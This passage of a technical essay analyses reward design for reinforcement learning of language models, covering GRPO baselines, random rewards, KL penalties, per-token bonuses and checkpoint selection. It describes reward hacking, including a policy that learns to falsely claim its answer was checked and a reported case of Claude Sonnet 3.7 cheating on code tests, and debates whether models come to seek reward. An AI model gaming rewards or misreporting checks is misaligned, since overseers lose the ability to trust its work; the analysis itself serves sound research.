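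These runs used a leave-one-out baseline without dividing by σ. Dividing would enlarge small gaps between scores, which helps if the scores are accurate. But it would enlarge errors just as much, and you can't tell from the scores alone whether a small gap comes from a compressed scale or from outputs that are almost equally good.

### Flaws that every output exploits

An exploited flaw in the reward starts as a specific error and becomes a shared one as the behaviour spreads. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to any answer that claims to have been checked, and making the claim lowers the answer's true quality from 5 to 4. An answer with the claim then scores 6, and one without it scores 5. In a group of eight, the averages and advantages before division by σ are:

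| Answers with the claim | Average quality | Average reward | Advantage with the claim | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.000 | 5.000 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4.875 | 5.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 4.500 | 5.500 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 | 4.125 | 5.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 4.000 | 6.000 | 0 | – |

The first answer to make the claim gets the largest push. With division by σ, its advantage is +2.65 whether the claim raises the score from 5 to 6 or only to 5.01. Once every answer makes the claim, they all get the same bonus, and subtracting the baseline removes it. Training then neither reinforces the claim nor removes it, though it can still improve other aspects of the answers. If one answer then omits the claim, it gets a negative advantage even though it is the best in the group.

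Correcting the reward model at that point doesn't immediately help, because all eight answers would score 4 instead of 6 and the advantages would still be zero. The policy can unlearn the claim only if it sometimes writes an answer without it, or if a KL penalty or another source of training data brings such answers back.

Whether a policy finds a flaw in its reward depends on the model that training starts from. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, notes that a policy too weak to trigger a flaw can't exploit it. It also cites experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B, unlike Qwen models of similar size, resisted exploiting its reward even after researchers primed it to do so.

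### Correct answers reached by guessing

A checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound solution. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that GRPO amplifies this error, because the only correct output in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 even if it was a guess.

The chance of a correct answer can be modelled as p_r + (1 − p_r)p_g, where p_r is the chance of reaching it by reasoning and p_g is the chance of guessing it when reasoning fails. On a question with four choices, p_g is about one quarter. If the policy reasons its way to the answer 10 per cent of the time, 32.5 per cent of its outputs are correct, and more than two thirds of those are guesses.

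A policy can also guess answers in ordinary mathematics data. Wang and colleagues classed 56 per cent of the answers to the 7,500 MATH training problems as coming from a limited set, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. A policy that always answered "2" would be right 2.7 per cent of the time.

But a large advantage for lucky guesses doesn't by itself make guessing more likely, because unlucky guesses get negative advantages. With pass/fail rewards, GRPO on average moves the policy along the gradient of its success rate. In the four-choice example, guesses succeed 25 per cent of the time and the policy succeeds 32.5 per cent of the time overall, so the average direct push on guessing is negative. If attempts to reason succeeded less often than guesses, the push would be positive, and guessing would be the better strategy under this reward, whatever the size of the advantages.

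SignBalance, the proposed remedy, gives every correct output in a group the same advantage c and every wrong one −c × k/(G − k), where k of the G outputs are correct. Correct guesses and correct reasoning still get equal advantages, but the weight of each prompt changes because the group's update is proportional to k/G instead of σ. With c = 1, this factor falls from 0.24 to 0.06 when one of 16 outputs is correct, and rises from 0.24 to 0.94 when 15 are correct. SignBalance therefore gives more weight to prompts that the policy already solves most of the time.

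A 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6 per cent on eight mathematics benchmarks when trained with SignBalance, compared with 34.2 with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, tested on a partly different set, the averages were 43.8 and 42.8. With SignBalance, the smaller model scored about 6 points higher on two multiple-choice tests, AQuA and SAT-Math, but 3 points lower on MATH-500, where guessing is harder. These results fit the idea that rare successes are less trustworthy on multiple-choice questions. They could also come from SignBalance's greater weight on easier prompts, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

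### Rewards with no information

Random rewards are an extreme case because they contain only error. If a coin flip decides each output's reward, every output's average advantage is zero, and the expected update is also zero for the first gradient step on fresh data. The policy may drift, but there is no obvious reason for it to get better at mathematics.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless found large improvements. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for a correct answer with several alternatives and keeping other settings constant. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before this training.

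| Output gets a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers still provides some information, because an output must state a readable answer to match the label. The random reward is unrelated to the output. When Shao and colleagues set the probability of a reward to zero, the model didn't change, as expected from the algebra.

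The gains depended heavily on the model and the test. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, training on correct answers had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains partly to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code as part of its solution without running it. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers used code, and 60.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the rest. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers using code to over 90 per cent. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score only to 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points. The rest of the 21.4-point gain must come from higher accuracy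 within each type of answer.

In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the change to GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose a token is equally likely to get a positive or negative advantage. The two kinds of update cancel on average while the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping blocks updates that would raise the probability further, but not those that would lower it. Below 0.8, it does the reverse. A token with an old probability of 0.9 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can only favour it. A rare token can reach either limit. The result may be a small bias towards what the model already tends to write.

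*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation. In its runs with the same model and random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. The paper also calculates that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence against the explanation than the runs without clipping, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards, while a small consistent bias from clipping can add up over many steps.

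They propose instead that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most outputs are already correct. By their formula, a group with n correct outputs out of G loses an average of n(G − n)/G in useful signal. This is all the signal that correct rewards would have provided, so the formula shows that strong models have less signal to lose, but not why random rewards would improve them.

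Test-set contamination is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 models saw common benchmarks during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8 per cent. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Training with random rewards might therefore help the model recall solutions it has already seen.

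Chen and colleagues object to the contamination explanation because a distilled Llama model also improved with random rewards, from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training collapsed. But they say the models used to create it show contamination on that benchmark, so this result doesn't rule the explanation out. A smaller Qwen-Math model that may also be contaminated did not make similar gains, so contamination alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce them.

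*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence that prompts also matter. An OLMo-2 model trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens responded very differently depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the strings. The instruction may bring out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforce.

*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the cause is still an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Until it is settled, a gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5-Math model is weak evidence that a reward was informative, unless the same model gains much less from random rewards. Random rewards might also have produced some of the gains that Zhu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH.

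## Where does the absolute level of a reward still matter?

People who design rewards disagree about what the number is for. Some think it should measure how good an output is, so giving a poor answer 8 out of 10 is an error whatever the other answers score. The 8 is acceptable to those who see a reward only as a tool for changing the policy, as long as training produces the right behaviour. The algebra of baselines settles part of this disagreement by showing which features of a reward affect the update. But developers also use rewards for other purposes, such as filtering outputs and deciding when to stop, and some of these depend on the absolute level.

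### Reward as a measure of how good an outcome is

Richard Sutton put forward the best-known statement of this view, the reward hypothesis, in 2004. He proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto add that a goal should specify what we want to achieve, not how, and concede that a single number may not be an adequate notion of a goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

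Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. For a language model, we can think of a history as a prompt and an output. They start from four classical conditions:

- The preferences rank any two gambles, or treat them as equally good.
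- They contain no cycles.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
- If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when they rank gambles by the average of some utility function. The preferences determine that function except for a positive scale factor and an added constant.

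Even if a reward measures goodness, its zero point has no meaning for whole outputs. If outputs A, B and C have rewards of 9, 8 and 6, then B is as good as a gamble that gives A two thirds of the time and C one third, because 9 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 8. This remains true if we subtract 10 from every reward. Raising B's reward to 8.9 doesn't change the ranking, but it makes B as good as a gamble that gives A about 97 per cent of the time and C otherwise. On this view, a reward has to get the relative sizes of the differences right, which takes more than a ranking but doesn't require an absolute scale.

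If the reward arrives in steps, the level matters more. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, that putting the same step in front of two histories may weaken or remove the preference between them but may not reverse it. Preferences that meet all five conditions correspond to a reward and a discount for each step, with the reward depending only on that step. The only change a developer can make to these rewards without changing the preferences is to multiply them all by the same positive number. Adding a constant to every step can change the preferences because, with no discounting, it adds more to a long history than to a short one.

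Without the fifth condition, the reward for a step may have to depend on everything that came before it. This is rarely a problem for language models, because a checker can read the whole output before scoring it.

A reward can also mark which action the developer wants without measuring quality. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is a particular deterministic policy, a reward of +1 for the wanted action and −1 for any other is enough.

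### Reward as a reinforcement schedule

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that a network trained by reinforcement learning will probably not come to value reward as its main aim. He describes reward as a reinforcement schedule that builds certain habits of computation into the network, rather than a measure of how good outcomes are, even relative to one another.

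In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever makes the robot recognise rubbish and put it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened decisions made for the sake of the button. He says in a note added in 2023 that the essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

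The original essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as not true in general for policy-gradient methods, and wrote instead that training uses reward to make certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. (One sentence near the end of the essay still makes the original claim.)

The original claim fails partly because, by the logit identity, the expected update weakens output B even though B earns a reward of 8. Even when an update strengthens an output, it changes the parameters that raise that output's probability fastest, which may not be the ones that did most to produce it.

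In the comments on Turner's essay, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a policy that understands the world well and chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that just tries to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policy over time. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, replied that this depends on what the policy tries during training. Christiano objected that limited exploration would teach a policy to want task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Byrnes answered that the two may match closely in the first examples the policy meets. The policy may then come to want the task done, and later avoid situations where one occurs without the other.

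Other critics thought that Turner had overstated a sound point. Chris van Merwijk said that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he co-wrote, already contained the basic idea. Turner quotes several textbook statements as mistakes, such as that an agent's job is to find a policy that maximises reinforcement. Daniel Filan defended these statements because the training algorithm does look for such a policy. Richard Ngo proposed distinguishing the algorithm's target from the trained policy's target, and avoiding the phrase "the agent's target", which could mean either.

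Olli Järviniemi wrote a favourable review of the essay, retracted it, and then reinstated it. In the later discussion, he says that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, although it isn't true by definition that a model will optimise for reward. His example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on the tests that checked its code.

### Reward as a multiplier of the learning rate

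Turner restated his view in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), saying that PPO's equations basically use reward to control the learning rate for each action in each situation. He adds in a footnote that he was simplifying for a not fully technical audience, and that the multiplier in the real equations is proportional to the advantage.

Drawing B produces a step of size 8 towards B if the multiplier is the raw reward, but a step of size 0.1 away from B if it is the advantage. Unlike an ordinary learning rate, the advantage of B can be negative, and it depends on the rewards of B and of the alternatives the policy might have written. It also changes as the policy improves.

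The advantage also links the two descriptions of reward. It is a multiplier in each sampled step, and it measures the output's reward relative to an estimate of the policy's expected reward J.

Turner is right that a reward doesn't measure an output's quality in isolation, because adding a constant to every output's reward for a prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. But his claim that reward does not express relative goodness is too strong as a description of training, since the direct push on each output is proportional to r − J. If a developer gives a lie a higher reward than an honest answer, training favours the lie. Ngo similarly said that rewarding agents for lying will tend to make them less honest.

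Turner's advice to think of reward as a tool also has some support. Two rewards can have the same best output and still lead training along very different paths. For example, lowering the score of a mediocre output can let the policy reach the best one much sooner. A developer might therefore deliberately choose a reward that misstates the quality of some outputs.

The algebra describes how the probabilities of outputs change. We can't use it to determine whether a trained model will care about reward, because many different internal motives could produce the same outputs. It is relevant to the argument about exploration, though, because the expected push on an output is proportional to the output's probability. If the policy would cheat once in a billion attempts, even a very large reward for cheating produces almost no direct push on average at first. The policy would seldom sample the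 cheat, but if it did and received the reward, the update could be large.

The absolute level of a reward can still affect the policy update if the baseline stays fixed when the rewards shift. The shift then changes the individual steps and, if the data come from an older policy, the expected update too.

### The KL penalty depends on the size of differences

Many developers add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. For one prompt, the policy then maximises

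E[r] − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*.

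Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β), so it cancels. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and β is 1:

| Rewards of A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 9, 8, 6 | 80.6% | 17.8% | 1.6% |
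| −1, −2, −4 | 80.6% | 17.8% | 1.6% |
| 18, 16, 12 | 92.4% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| 4.5, 4, 3 | 68.8% | 25.0% | 6.1% |

With a KL penalty, the size of the differences between rewards affects the final policy as well as the speed of training, so ranking responses correctly isn't enough. If the rewards are too far apart, the policy loses most of its variety, and if they are too close together, it barely moves from the reference model. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes this dependence on scale.

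An output becomes more likely than under the reference model if its reward is above β log Z. In the example with rewards of 9, 8 and 6, this threshold is about 8.52, so only A, with a reward of 9, becomes more likely. The threshold always lies between the reference model's average reward (8.1) and the highest reward (9), and it moves from the average toward the maximum as the penalty weakens. Adding 10 to every reward also raises the threshold by 10.

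Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, reached a policy similar to the one a KL penalty produces by changing the baseline instead. Their method subtracts a running estimate of the reward for the particular action taken. This breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the output, so it changes what the policy learns. Each action's logit rises by its reward and then stops, because the estimate then equals the reward. In their simplest setting, the final logits are the initial logits plus the rewards, which is the KL optimum with β = 1. If two actions start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, they end up with probabilities of 27 and 73 per cent.

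The level of the rewards affects how long training takes to reach its end point, but not the end point itself. Suppose pizza earns 10, cookies earn 11, and the policy tries pizza first. Pizza's logit rises by 10, the probability of cookies falls to about 0.005 per cent, and the policy then needs about 22,000 draws on average to try cookies. If the rewards are −1 and 0 instead, the first draw of pizza lowers its logit by 1, and the probability of cookies rises to 73 per cent. Turner and Einhorn suggest that lower rewards might encourage exploration in this way.

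In their one experiment, a small transformer played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own earlier moves. With PPO, it immediately settled on alternating between cooperation and defection, the strategy with the highest return. With the new method, it kept a mixed strategy, but the results differed between trials, and the model may have been drifting towards choosing at random.

### Prompts compete by the size of their differences

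A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. Suppose one adjustable number sets how often the model gives a long answer to two prompts that come up equally often, and it currently does so half the time. On the first prompt, the long answer scores 1 point more than the short one. On the second, it scores 3 points less. The gradients are

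first prompt: 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = +0.25
second prompt: 0.5 × 0.5 × (−3) = −0.75.

Suppose two prompts contribute gradients of +0.25 and −0.75, where a positive gradient favors long answers. They add up to −0.5, so the model learns to give short answers to both. Adding 100 to every score on the first prompt changes nothing. Multiplying those scores by 5 raises the first gradient to +1.25 and the total to +0.5, so the model learns to give long answers to both. The rankings alone can't determine which length the model learns, because the long answer scores higher on the first prompt and the short answer scores higher on the second.

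A developer who combines many kinds of prompts is also deciding how much a point of reward on one kind is worth relative to a point on another. A reward model fitted to human comparisons sets these relative values oddly, because the differences between its scores measure how consistently people agree. If 95 per cent of people prefer one layout of a table, the fitted gap between the two layouts is about 2.9. If 60 per cent prefer the safer of two pieces of medical advice, the gap is about 0.4. The layout then carries about seven times as much weight in training, although the medical advice matters more.

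### A constant per token is not a constant per output

A baseline removes a constant that every output receives once. If every token receives the constant, an output of L tokens gets L times as much, and the total depends on the output. Suppose the policy writes two answers to a prompt equally often, a short one of 100 tokens that scores 0.8 and a long one of 500 tokens that scores 0.7:

| Change to the reward | Short answer | Long answer | Gradient on the short answer's logit |
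|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.025 |
| Add 0.4 to each output | 1.2 | 1.1 | +0.025 |
| Add 0.001 to each token | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.075 |
| Subtract 0.001 from each token | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.125 |

A bonus of 0.001 per token gives the worse answer a higher total reward than the better one. Any bonus above 0.00025 would do so, because the worse answer is 400 tokens longer and its reward without the bonus is only 0.1 lower. Subtracting the group mean doesn't help, because it removes only the bonus that an output of average length would get, and every longer output still gains an advantage from the bonus.

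The same problem can arise by accident when a reward model scores each step of a solution and the training program adds up the scores. Ten steps that score 0.6 each total 6, while five steps that score 0.9 each total 4.5. If the developer subtracts 1 from every score, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, the totals become −4 and −0.5, and the shorter, better solution gets the higher reward. If the program averages the scores instead of adding them, this shift doesn't change which solution gets the higher reward.

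A penalty for each turn can teach a policy to give up. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 30 per cent of the time, receives a reward of 1 for success, and always needs 20 turns. Without a penalty, the expected reward is 0.3 for trying and 0 for giving up. With a penalty of 0.02 per turn, it is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 for trying and −0.02 for giving up on the first turn.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* gives a reward of +1 for a wanted action and −1 for any other. This works if the policy takes a fixed number of actions, but a language model can stop at any point, so it can get more reward by making a mistake and writing a longer output. Suppose the wanted output is three tokens followed by a stop, for a total reward of 4. If the policy writes an unwanted token instead of stopping, and the wanted continuation from there takes six more actions, the total is 3 − 1 + 6 = 8. Subtracting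 1 from every reward fixes this, because wanted actions then get 0 and all others get −2. The wanted output totals 0, and any output with an unwanted action totals less.

Some rewards for individual steps are safe. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. They proved that the best policies stay the same if the extra reward for moving from situation s to s′ has the form

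γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any function of the situation. They also proved that no other form is safe in every environment.

If γ is 1 and the potential Φ is zero at the end of every output, the extra rewards for an output add up to −Φ(prompt). This sum is the same for all outputs to that prompt, so it acts like a constant added once to each output's reward. For example, let Φ be an estimate of the policy's chance of success. If Φ goes from 0.2 at the prompt to 0.6 and then 0.5, and the output ends there, the extra rewards are +0.4, −0.1 and −0.5, which add up to −0.2. Rewarding the rises without penalizing the falls would give a policy extra reward for making mistakes and correcting them. Similarly, a bonus of 0.001 per token is safe only if the whole bonus is subtracted at the last step.

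PPO's one-step error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the reward plus a shaping term that uses the critic's prediction as the potential. Turner cites reward shaping as the most prominent exception to the view that rewards represent what a designer ultimately wants. PPO's term fits his description well, because it can help the policy learn without measuring which finished output is better.

### Thresholds, checkpoints and stopping

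The absolute level of a reward matters in methods that compare it with a fixed threshold. In one form of rejection sampling, the developer samples many outputs, discards those that score below the threshold, and trains the model to imitate the rest. If the outputs come from the current policy, the first training step is, in expectation, a policy-gradient step that replaces the original reward with 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for those that fail.

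This differs from subtracting the threshold as a baseline, as the logit gradients for the three outputs show:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 9, 8, 6 | +0.45 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| The same, subtracting 8.5 | +0.45 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| The same, imitating outputs above 8.5 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Rewards 10, 9, 7, imitating outputs above 8.5 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

Subtracting 8.5 does not change the expected update. With filtering, however, adding 1 to every reward lets B pass, and training then strengthens B instead of weakening it. Filtering therefore depends on the reward's level relative to the threshold. It also ignores differences between outputs that pass, so A's lead over B no longer affects training.

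Filtering outputs from many prompts with a single reward threshold works only if the same score reflects the same quality on every prompt. A reward model fitted to comparisons within each prompt doesn't ensure this, so the filter may keep every output for one prompt and none for another. Keeping the highest-scoring output for each prompt avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, but it keeps an output even when all of them are bad.

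Some prompt filters also depend on the absolute level of the reward, such as one that drops a prompt as too easy when its average score is above 0.9. A filter that drops a prompt because all its outputs score the same uses only the differences between scores.

Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and often keep the one with the highest average reward on a fixed set of test prompts. Adding the same constant to every checkpoint's reward doesn't affect this comparison, but an error that all outputs share at one checkpoint can be absent at another. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates answers that claim to have been checked. As that claim spreads, the average reward rises from 5 to 6 while the true quality falls from 5 to 4, so the developer picks the worse checkpoint.

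If a developer replaces the reward model partway through a run and the new one scores everything 2 points higher, GRPO's advantages don't change, but the later checkpoints look better than they are. To compare the checkpoints, the developer has to score them all again with the same reward model.

A stopping rule depends on the absolute level of reward if it names a target, such as a success rate of 95 per cent. The developer can't use advantages to check whether the model has reached the target, because GRPO's advantages always average zero, however good the model is. A group that scores 0.1 and 0.2 has the same advantages as one that scores 0.8 and 0.9. A developer who stops when the average reward levels off needs only the changes over time, but can't tell from these whether the model has finished learning or is stuck. If the policy has settled on a mediocre output that scores 0.8, the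 developer needs to know that a score of 1 is possible to see that the model could still improve.
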